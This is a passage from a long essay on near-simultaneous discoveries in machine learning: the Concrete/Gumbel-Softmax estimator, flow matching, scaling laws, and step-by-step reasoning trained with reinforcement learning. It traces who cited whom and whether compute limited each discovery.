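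Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) posted this idea in *The Concrete Distribution* one day before Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) posted it in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Both papers derive the same formula for the probability density of the shares, but they differ mainly in how they use it. When the loss contains the log-probability of a choice, Maddison and colleagues replace that term with the density of the smooth version, so the loss remains a valid bound for the smooth model. Jang and colleagues do not replace it, and accept that their training loss is no longer a bound. They also propose a variant that makes a real choice in the forward pass and uses the smooth version only to compute gradients.

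Maddison and colleagues call the paper by Jang and colleagues concurrent, and Jang and colleagues describe the Concrete distribution as an independent discovery. Nobody can copy a paper like this in a day, but it is harder to rule out that the groups had heard of each other's work. Google owned DeepMind, and Shixiang Gu of the Google Brain group had already written a paper with Andriy Mnih of the DeepMind group on training networks with random units. Neither paper mentions such contact.

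The two groups also had a source in common. The main component of Jang and colleagues' method was the Gumbel-Max trick, for which they cite a 2014 paper whose first author, Chris Maddison, was in the other group. If Maddison had gone into another field, perhaps neither group would have made the discovery. That probably overstates his importance, since other machine-learning researchers had used the trick in 2011 and 2012. Still, two discoverers who depend on the same person's earlier work are weaker evidence against the individual view than two who don't.

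In the same year, Tomáš Kočiský and colleagues had produced a substitute by passing ordinary bell-curve noise through a softmax. Maddison and colleagues tested this kind of noise as a control in handwritten-digit models whose hidden units each choose among four options. The best control scored 88.7, compared with 86.7 for the Concrete version (lower is better). Without either paper, the field would have had a slightly worse method and perhaps improved it before long.

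The method takes much less computation than working through every class in turn, and Jang and colleagues measured a tenfold speedup with 100 classes. By 2020 it was widely used and had its own function in Google's TensorFlow software, according to *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020).

### Learning a velocity

By 2022 the best-known image generators were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Flow matching does a similar job with simpler mathematics. It treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and learns the velocity at which a point of pure noise should move to become an image.

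To train the network, the program draws a random noise point *x*₀, a training image *x*₁ and a time *t* between 0 and 1. It mixes the two points to get a position on the straight line between them,

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁.

A point that travels this line in one unit of time has the constant velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀. The network *v* sees only the position and the time, and has to predict that velocity:

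*L* = average of ‖*v*(*x*ₜ, *t*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀)‖².

To generate an image, the program starts from new noise, uses the network to predict the velocity, moves the point a short way, and repeats until *t* reaches 1.

It is not obvious that this should work, because many lines cross at the same place. Suppose the data consist of single numbers, half of them 1 and half of them 3, and the noise comes from the standard bell curve. Halfway through, a point at position 1 may be travelling from −1 to 3 with velocity 4, or it may have started at 1 and be staying there with velocity 0. Both are equally likely. If the network predicts *v*, its average loss at this point is

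½[(*v* − 4)² + (*v* − 0)²] = (*v* − 2)² + 4.

The best prediction is therefore 2, the average velocity. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved that this holds in general in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. Nobody can calculate the average velocity of all the lines through a point when the data are photographs. But training on one random line at a time gives, on average, the same gradient as training on the average velocity, because the two losses differ only by a constant (4 in the example). Points that follow the average velocity take different routes from the original lines, but they have the same distribution at every moment, so they end up distributed like the data.

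### Three papers and one loss

Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, published exactly the straight-line loss above and called the method rectified flow. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, allowed any smooth path between the two points and used a curved one in their main experiments. Lipman and colleagues allowed a family of paths that includes those of diffusion models, and got their best results with a straight one. Their version leaves a small spread *s* around each image at the end. The table gives each method's position and target velocity, with values for a path from −1 to 3 at the halfway point and *s* = 0.01.

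| Method | Position at time *t* | Velocity to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow | (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁ | *x*₁ − *x*₀ | 1 and 4 |
| Flow matching, straight path | (1 − (1 − *s*)*t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁ | *x*₁ − (1 − *s*)*x*₀ | 0.995 and 3.99 |
| Stochastic interpolant, curved path | cos(π*t*/2)*x*₀ + sin(π*t*/2)*x*₁ | (π/2)(cos(π*t*/2)*x*₁ − sin(π*t*/2)*x*₀) | 1.41 and 4.44 |

If *s* is 0, the top two rows are identical. The stochastic interpolant gives the same result with a straight path. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden write the loss as the average of |*v*|² − 2*v* · (velocity of the path), which only leaves out a term that the network cannot affect. In the example, this loss is *v*² − 4*v*, which also has its minimum at 2.

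Each group's additions are more distinctive. Liu and colleagues wanted to generate images in very few steps, but the learned routes bend where the original lines crossed, so a program has to follow them in small steps. In *Flow Straight and Fast*, they ran the trained model, recorded where each noise point ended up, and trained a second model on those pairs. In the one-number example, the routes of a flow cannot cross, so noise below zero ends at 1 and noise above zero ends at 3. The new pairs include −1 with 1 and 1 with 3, whose lines run parallel, and a single step now takes each point to the right place. The starting points need not be noise, so the same method can also turn photographs of people into photographs of cats.

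Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden proved a limit on how far the generated distribution can be from the real one, given the error in the learned velocity. Lipman and colleagues ran the largest experiments, training the same network with different methods on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. They compared the results by FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Flow matching with straight paths scored 14.45 with 138 network calls per image, while a standard diffusion loss scored 17.36 with 264. The early advantage was more in speed and simplicity than in top image quality. On the small CIFAR-10 images, flow matching scored 6.35, worse than the 3.17 that Jonathan Ho and colleagues had reported in 2020 for a diffusion model with a different network.

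Lipman and colleagues describe the other two papers as concurrent, and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden call the other two "co-incident works". The Texas group published first, so it had no other paper to acknowledge. The title pages show no shared author or institution. The three groups also approached the problem differently. The Texas paper starts from the problem of matching points from two distributions, the New York paper from how a density changes over time, and the Meta paper from a type of model called a continuous normalizing flow.

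Continuous normalizing flows, which date from 2018, generate data by following a learned velocity. Ricky Chen, one of the Meta group, had helped to introduce them. But training them required simulating the whole path from noise to data at every training step, which was too slow for large images. In 2020 Yang Song and colleagues showed that every diffusion model has an equivalent deterministic flow. Diffusion models were trained by simple regression and worked very well, so a natural question was whether flows could be trained directly by regression too.

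The New York and Meta papers both cite two unsuccessful attempts, one from 2021 that was hard to scale to high dimensions and one from July 2022 that gave biased gradients. Four of the five Meta researchers had worked on the July attempt. Lipman and colleagues add that one of their central theorems also follows from a result that Stefano Peluchetti published in 2021. Because the goal and the failed attempts had already been published, it is not very surprising that three groups succeeded within a month.

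### Flow matching in 2025 and 2026

Flow matching has become a standard method. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists large-scale uses in images, video, speech, audio, proteins and robotics. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) uses it to label images as well as generate them, and treats diffusion models as a special case. Four years on, *Unified Number-Free Text-to-Motion Generation Via Flow Matching* (2026) still uses the straight path, training on *x*₁ − *x*₀ to generate human movements from written descriptions. *Flow Matching with Arbitrary Auxiliary Paths* (2026) cites variants for DNA design and for data that must obey physical laws. Theorists are still working out the guarantees. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) points out that the ideal velocity may grow without limit as *t* approaches 1, and therefore stops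 the flow slightly early.

Some of these papers no longer credit all three groups. When they introduce the method, *Flow Matching Guide and Code* cites all three, *Symmetrical Flow Matching* cites the Meta and Texas groups, and the 2026 paper on generalization bounds cites only the Meta group. Someone who read only the 2026 paper would take flow matching for a singleton, so anyone who tries to detect multiples from citations can miss them.

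### What the gaps measure

The table gives the dates the papers became public, which depend heavily on conference deadlines. Six of the seven papers appeared at ICLR, an annual conference. Kingma and Welling posted theirs on the day of that year's deadline, the two groups of 2016 posted in the two days before theirs, and the New York and Meta groups posted in the eight days after theirs. A group that had an idea in March and another that had it in August would still publish in the same week if both were aiming for the same conference. A rival's preprint can also bring publication dates closer together, because a group that sees one has a strong reason to post its own work at once.

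The discovery dates may therefore be months apart, and the one-day gap in 2016 is not thirty times as impressive as the gap of about a month in 2022. This uncertainty matters less for estimating how much later each idea would have appeared without the first group. If the later groups had already done most of their work, the delay would have been weeks in all three cases, or at most a few months if they had put off publishing.

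### Whether the ideas needed large computers

None of the three ideas needed faster hardware than was available in the late 1990s. Kingma and Welling trained on an ordinary processor that performed 40 billion operations a second and took 20 to 40 minutes per million training examples, or 5 to 10 × 10¹³ operations. The late-1990s workstation used in the earlier estimates, at a hundred million operations a second, would have taken 6 to 11 days. A million examples is fewer than twenty passes through the 60,000 handwritten digits, so a full set of experiments would have been very slow, but a small, convincing experiment was possible.

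The networks of 2016 were just as small. One that Jang and colleagues trained has about 314,000 weights. At six operations per weight, a hundred passes through 50,000 digits take about 9 × 10¹² operations, which would run in roughly a day on the same workstation.

Flow matching used more compute, though not much by the standards of 2022. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden trained their image models on a single graphics card. Lipman and colleagues used two for CIFAR-10 and 32 for their largest images. Both groups also tested their methods on two-dimensional patterns such as a checkerboard, which need very little computing. Compute mattered indirectly, because large diffusion models had shown in the preceding two years that this family of methods was worth the effort, and this drew people to the problem.

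If compute was not the constraint, something else must explain the waiting times. The ingredients of the variational autoencoder had been published by 1995, and small experiments were feasible soon afterwards, but the idea took about fifteen more years to appear. Smooth approximations to random choices followed the reparameterization trick by less than three years. Flow matching came less than two years after the result of Song and colleagues, or four years after continuous normalizing flows. The waits were much shorter once deep learning had become popular, as one would expect if they depend mainly on how many people are working on a problem. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and these three attract notice because the groups finished so close together.

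Software probably helped too. Maddison and colleagues explain that libraries such as Theano and TensorFlow compute gradients automatically, so a researcher who makes another operation smooth can use it at once in any network. This made such ideas easier to try and made it obvious which ones to look for. In the 1990s, researchers generally had to derive and program a new model's gradients themselves.

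These cases therefore support a version of the input view in which the inputs that matter are shared knowledge and researchers' time. But the relevant researchers may have been few. Mnih wrote the 2013 paper with Wierstra, another with Gu, and then *The Concrete Distribution*. Kingma, who co-wrote the variational autoencoder paper, and Ben Poole, who co-wrote the Gumbel-Softmax paper, both worked with Song on the 2020 paper that prepared the way for flow matching. If progress depended on a few dozen people who read one another's papers and wrote some together, two or three of them could easily reach the same idea in the same month. Doubling the number of machine-learning researchers would not necessarily double the number who could reach such an idea.

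## Scaling laws: a regularity that took large experiments to see

The ideas behind recent generative models needed little computing power, but researchers can find a scaling law only by doing many training runs, because it is a pattern in the results. The law describes how a network's error falls as researchers add data, parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) or compute. Forecasts that project AI progress from its inputs depend on such laws. Researchers at Bell Labs fitted a small version in 1993, although the usual account credits OpenAI with the discovery in January 2020.

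### What a power law predicts

The simplest scaling law is a power law. For compute *C*, it has the form

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)ᵅ,

where *C*₀ is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured an α of 0.050 for the best use of compute. Ten times more compute then multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.891, a fall of about 11 percent.

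A language model's loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 5 percent. From there, ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.67, a probability of 6.9 percent, and a hundred times the compute lowers it to 2.38. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

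A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so one can extend it with a ruler. The line can't keep falling forever, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Many versions of the law therefore add a floor, and only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks.

### From handwritten digits to language models

At Bell Labs, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to save computer time. They had many possible designs for recognizing handwritten digits, and training just one of them on the full 60,000 images could take three weeks. For *D* training examples, they modelled the errors as

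test error = *a* + *b*/*D*ᵅ,  training error = *a* − *b*/*D*ᵅ.

The two errors add up to 2*a* for any *D*, and their difference is 2*b*/*D*ᵅ. If a network has a test error of 8 percent and a training error of 4 percent, then *a* is 6 percent. If α is 1, doubling the data halves the gap, and the errors become 7 and 5 percent.

They tried this on a modified version of LeNet, a well-known digit-reading network. From runs on up to 12,000 images, the formula predicted that the new network's test error at 60,000 images would be less than half of the old one's. They then trained on all 60,000, and the result agreed well with the prediction. They used the law to choose between designs and did not study what happens as networks grow.

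In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested whether such curves hold across machine learning. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of each dataset, and searched for the best network size as the data grew. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

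Hestness and colleagues found power laws in all four fields, but with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, while theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. With ten times the data, the error of their image classifiers roughly halved, but the loss of their word-level language models fell by only 14 percent. Better model designs reduced error at every data size but did not increase the exponent. They concluded that progress from new designs often depends on "unreliable epiphany", whereas progress from more data and compute is predictable.

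Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, gave a single formula for error based on data and model size. On ImageNet, they fitted it to small runs, with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters and an eighth of the images, and their predictions for larger runs were off by 4.5 percent on average. On a language dataset, the average error of the predictions was 0.5 percent. They also showed how to use the formula to find the mix of data and model size that reaches a given error with the least compute.

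Four months later, Kaplan and colleagues published the OpenAI study, which covered a much wider range. They found that a Transformer's loss follows a power law in parameters, data or compute, as long as the other two are not limiting it. The model's shape had little effect, even when they changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, so that with ten times the compute, the model would grow about 5.4-fold and the data only 1.9-fold.

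| Work | Training data | Parameters | Form of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues | up to 60,000 images | not varied systematically | *a* + *b*/*D*ᵅ |
| Hestness and colleagues | ranges of 100- to 1,000-fold | 89,000 to 193 million | *b*/*D*ᵅ |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | up to 100 million words or 1.2 million images | about 3,000 to 45 million | *a* + *b*/*D*ᵅ + *c*/*N*ᵝ |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 768 to 1.5 billion | [(*N*₀/*N*)ᵞ + *D*₀/*D*]ᵝ |

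Here *N* is the number of parameters. Rosenfeld and colleagues also added a term for networks that are too small, or trained on too little data, to do better than guessing.

### The correction of 2022

The advice to favour larger models turned out to be wrong. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways, and each time found that data and model size should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, both should grow about 3.2-fold. Their fitted law was

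*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸.

DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. To test the law, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

| Model | Floor | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
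| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

By this formula, Gopher's main weakness was a lack of training data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test and scored 67.5 percent on one broad exam, over seven points higher than Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the training steps, which normally shrinks during a run. The OpenAI team had used one learning-rate schedule for all its models and estimated the results of shorter training from the loss partway through long runs. At that point the steps were still large, so the loss was higher than in a run planned to end there. Many of OpenAI's models were also small, under 100 million parameters, and the best balance shifts somewhat with scale.

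Later work has mostly upheld the correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups also found that model size and training data should grow roughly equally, although one found that the best balance depends on the quality of the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calls the result a "durable guide". The Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often deliberately use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

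Long extrapolations are less certain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to repeat the work, and that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) reanalysed four published sets of training runs. They fitted a curve to each with the standard method, then looked for other curves that matched the same data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. A curve with a high floor and a steep fall can look much like one with a low floor and a gentle fall until the models get much larger. Mlodozeniec and Frei still call scaling laws an important tool for developing frontier models.

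### Who knew about whom

None of the four later groups cites the Bell Labs paper, which was apparently forgotten until *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) named it as the earliest such fit for multilayer networks that its authors knew of. The Baidu result therefore looks like a rediscovery. But the Bell Labs and Baidu groups both cite a 1992 paper on the statistical mechanics of learning, a body of theory that already predicted power laws. The Baidu team's more surprising findings were that the laws held in so many fields and had such small exponents.

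OpenAI's work was not independent of Baidu's. Kaplan and colleagues cite the Baidu papers as perhaps the closest to their own, and the two groups had people in common. According to *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, Dario Amodei recalled on a podcast that he had noticed a similar pattern while working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014. He said this after the laws became famous, so it is weak evidence by itself, but a 2016 paper on the speech system Deep Speech 2, with Amodei as first author, supports it. As Hestness and colleagues note, that paper showed power-law gains from more data. Gregory Diamos worked on both that paper and the 2017 study. Amodei later moved to OpenAI, where he guided the 2020 project.

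Two other researchers also connected the groups. Rewon Child, who co-wrote the OpenAI study, had written a 2017 speech paper with several of the Deep Speech 2 researchers. Heewoo Jun, one of the Baidu authors, co-wrote OpenAI's October 2020 follow-up (listed in the bibliography of *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws*, 2025).

The best candidate for a doublet is the joint law for data and model size, which Rosenfeld and colleagues published in September 2019 and Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020. Kaplan and colleagues write that the 2019 paper appeared after they had completed their work. This claim is more credible because their formula is different and their experiments would have been hard to do in four months. The two groups worked independently of each other, but both started from the Baidu study.

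Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has the same form as the core of Rosenfeld's 2019 formula, and they minimize compute in much the same way. They cite neither Rosenfeld nor Hestness, and derive their formula from a standard statistical breakdown of error. They may have found it independently, but they had certainly read the OpenAI paper, which mentions Rosenfeld's formula.

### What compute contributed

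Experiments on digits could show a power law in 1993 because the exponents were large. With an exponent α of 1, ten times the data removes 90 percent of the error above the floor. Language models improve so slowly with scale that researchers need a wide range of sizes to tell a power law from other curves.

Suppose loss falls as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.076, OpenAI's figure for parameters. Over a tenfold range of sizes, a logarithmic curve through the same end points would differ from the power law by only 0.4 percent at the midpoint. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varied by about 0.05 between repeated training runs, which is more than 1 percent of a loss of 4, so this variation would hide the difference. Over a millionfold range, the gap would be 14 percent. The OpenAI study covered about a two-millionfold range.

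Narrower studies left doubt about whether performance follows a power law. In 2017 another group concluded that image classifiers' accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. Even after the OpenAI paper, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) described power laws as only a good candidate, because researchers had hardly tested them against alternatives.

The Baidu study was far beyond the computers of the 1990s. It used 50 years of processor time, which is about 6 × 10²¹ operations at the four trillion a second assumed earlier for a graphics card. A late-1990s workstation would have needed about two million years to do the same work. But the study by Rosenfeld and colleagues was much smaller. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, so one pass through 100 million words takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or under two hours on the same card. A well-equipped university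 group could probably have run a similar study soon after graphics cards became common in deep learning, around 2012. Amodei says he saw the pattern in 2014, and the Baidu team published broad evidence three years later. This short delay fits the input view well.

The 2022 correction to OpenAI's scaling law fits this explanation less well. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one of the size OpenAI's law recommended and one of the size they recommended, and theirs did better. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so OpenAI could have trained both models in 2020 with less than 1 percent of that compute. The two-year delay was probably due more to trust in the published result than to a lack of computers.

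### Finding the pattern and acting on it

Hestness and colleagues suggested using their curves to decide how much data to collect and how much computing capacity to build. But their largest networks often ran out of memory, and their language models improved so slowly with more data that scaling them up must have looked expensive.

OpenAI acted on the pattern within months. All ten researchers who wrote the January 2020 study also co-wrote the paper on GPT-3, which came out that year with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the study. This was still a gamble, because a scaling law predicts the loss, and Kaplan and colleagues said they did not know whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They also had no theory to explain why the laws held, and noted that their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters.

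Other developers then copied the approach, including its mistake. Jurassic-1, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model were all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3, although Megatron-Turing had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this pattern to OpenAI's scaling paper and the example of GPT-3. So four of the largest training runs of the period reflected one team's estimate, and that team affected both how much compute the field used and how efficiently the field used it.

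## Step-by-step reasoning in language models: from prompts in 2020 to reinforcement learning in 2025

A language model often fails a maths problem when it has to answer at once, but solves the same problem if it first writes out the steps. Users began prompting models to do this in 2020, almost as soon as a model was large enough for it to work. Later, companies trained models to reason at length with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Two Chinese companies published this training method within days of each other in January 2025, but OpenAI had already shown that this kind of training was possible.

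### Asking for the working

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, so if it answers a long problem immediately, all the work has to fit into the few tokens of the answer. If it writes down intermediate results first, they become part of the text it continues from. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly gave 27. When the prompt included a worked solution to a similar problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

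By July 2020, within two months of GPT-3's announcement, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on the model, were posting examples of step-by-step reasoning. A character in the game who explained each step of a sum often got it right where a direct question failed. In early 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described prompts that tell a model to split a problem into steps. Later that year Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", focusing particularly on programs, as *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few problems with solutions written in ordinary language. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the worked examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised one GPT-3 model's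 score on a set of school maths problems from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) credits this discovery with making the method easy to use.

These five discoveries were not all independent. Maarten Bosma of Google co-wrote both the scratchpad paper and the chain-of-thought paper, in which Wei and colleagues also thank four other scratchpad authors for helpful discussions. Kojima's group built on the chain-of-thought paper. The two groups most likely to have found the idea independently are the players of 2020 and the researchers at Google, whose review of earlier work does not mention the game. But the players had posted their examples publicly, so the idea could have reached Google by word of mouth.

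### Why nobody saw it earlier

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on models of many sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The GPT-3 model sizes are presumed, because OpenAI did not state them.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
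| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues found that all seven models they tested with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse when writing out steps, because the steps were fluent but illogical. A 20-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3 points. The researchers put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, although writing out steps already tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

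The benefit came from the content of the steps. When the largest LaMDA model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no intermediate results, it scored 6.4 percent, about the same as when it answered directly. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either.

Before GPT-3, the largest language models had about 17 billion parameters, so somebody who tried the method on school maths in 2019 would have concluded that it did not work. It helped a little more on easier tasks, such as joining the last letters of two names, where steps raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from under 3 percent to over 18 percent. Getting the steps from a prompt alone required a large model, but researchers had been training smaller networks to write out solutions since at least 2017, when Wang Ling and colleagues did it for algebra problems.

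This is the clearest case so far of compute determining when a discovery was made. The method became feasible with GPT-3 in mid-2020, and people with no laboratory or research budget found it within weeks. They needed access to the model, which OpenAI at first gave directly to only a few people, but players of the game could use it too. The idea was also easy to think of, since schoolteachers have always told pupils to show their working. Researchers began using the method widely only after another year and a half, once a paper had reported systematic measurements.

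### Training on answers that can be checked

Prompting can only bring out reasoning that a model already produces some of the time. An obvious next step is to train the model on its own successes. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues did this with STaR, which repeatedly collected a model's chains of thought, kept those that ended in the right answer and trained the model on them.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasoned at length before answering and did far better at competition maths than earlier models. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to reason. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but otherwise hid the reasoning from users, and it did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the data.

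In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the full training method for its Tulu 3 models. One stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewarded the model only if a program could confirm that its maths answer was right or that its response followed an instruction, such as a word limit. This raised scores by a few points but did not produce the long reasoning seen in o1.

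DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 the same day. Both published papers on how they had trained their models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe a simpler model, R1-Zero, which they trained from DeepSeek's existing base model, V3, by repeating the following loop:

1. The program draws 32 questions with known answers, such as competition maths problems or coding tasks with tests.
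2. The model writes 16 solutions to each.
3. A checker gives each solution a reward for a correct final answer, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
4. The program compares each solution with the other 15 for the same question, and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison uses a quantity called the advantage. If solution *i* has the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

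*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and 4 have the right answer. The format reward is the same for all of them, so we can leave it out. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives each correct solution an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

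The program then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*.

Here ρᵢ is the solution's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function limits this ratio to a fixed range, so making a good solution more likely than the range allows in one step brings no further gain. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

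R1-Zero's training does not grade the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Part of this growth depended on the researchers, who doubled the maximum solution length at step 8,200. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point.

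R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train R1, Guo and colleagues started with a few thousand readable examples and then alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarizes. The table compares the results and includes the December 2024 version of o1 for reference. DeepSeek used OpenAI's figures for o1 because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

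| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (percent correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (percent correct) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces programming contests (percentile among humans) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 94 | 96.6 |

### The same recipe twice

DeepSeek and Moonshot made the same main choices. Both rewarded the final answer and let the solutions grow very long. Neither used tree search, which explores many partial solutions, or a process reward model, a second network that grades each step. They also didn't use a value model, a network that predicts the eventual reward partway through a solution. Tulu 3 did, as part of an older algorithm called PPO.

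The details differ more. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, while Moonshot first trained its model on a small set of long worked solutions, as DeepSeek did for R1. Moonshot also used a different formula for updating the weights, penalized solutions that were longer than necessary, and trained on images as well as text. Only DeepSeek released its model's weights.

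DeepSeek's tests suggest that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm did not matter much. On a set of maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its default settings, but came close once the researchers had tuned it. PPO dates from 2017, so GRPO saved memory and effort but was probably not necessary for the method to work. Guo and colleagues say the keys to the method are a capable base model, hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute.

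The base model was the hardest of these to get. DeepSeek began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters improved substantially. This is probably partly because reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. A model with a 15 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance on each attempt is 0.1 percent, that falls to 1.6 percent, and nearly all the attempts are wasted.

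The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 512 chips a little over eight days, and renting them would have cost about $202,000. Training its base model, V3, was far more expensive. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times as many as for GPT-3. A university group could have paid for the new training stage, but not for a base model like V3.

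Small models could also reason in steps, though, if they were trained on the right text. Guo and colleagues trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written with R1's help. It scored 28.9 percent on AIME, three times as much as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, was about the same size as this small model, but no such training text existed in 2019, and it took a large model to produce it.

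By 2022 a few companies had models with several hundred billion parameters, along with PPO, chain-of-thought prompting and sets of maths problems with known answers. If those models were good enough, reinforcement learning on such problems was feasible about two years before o1. They may not have been, because the method's later success with DeepSeek-V3 may have depended on the large amount of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in V3's training text. Any delay was at most about two years, compared with twenty for backpropagation, and it came when the field already had plenty of money and researchers.

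### What o1 gave away

R1 and k1.5 look like a textbook doublet, and they may be one if we consider only the two companies. The papers came out on the same day, so neither could have copied the other. Without DeepSeek, k1.5 would still have made the method public that day, although R1's downloadable weights surely helped the method spread.

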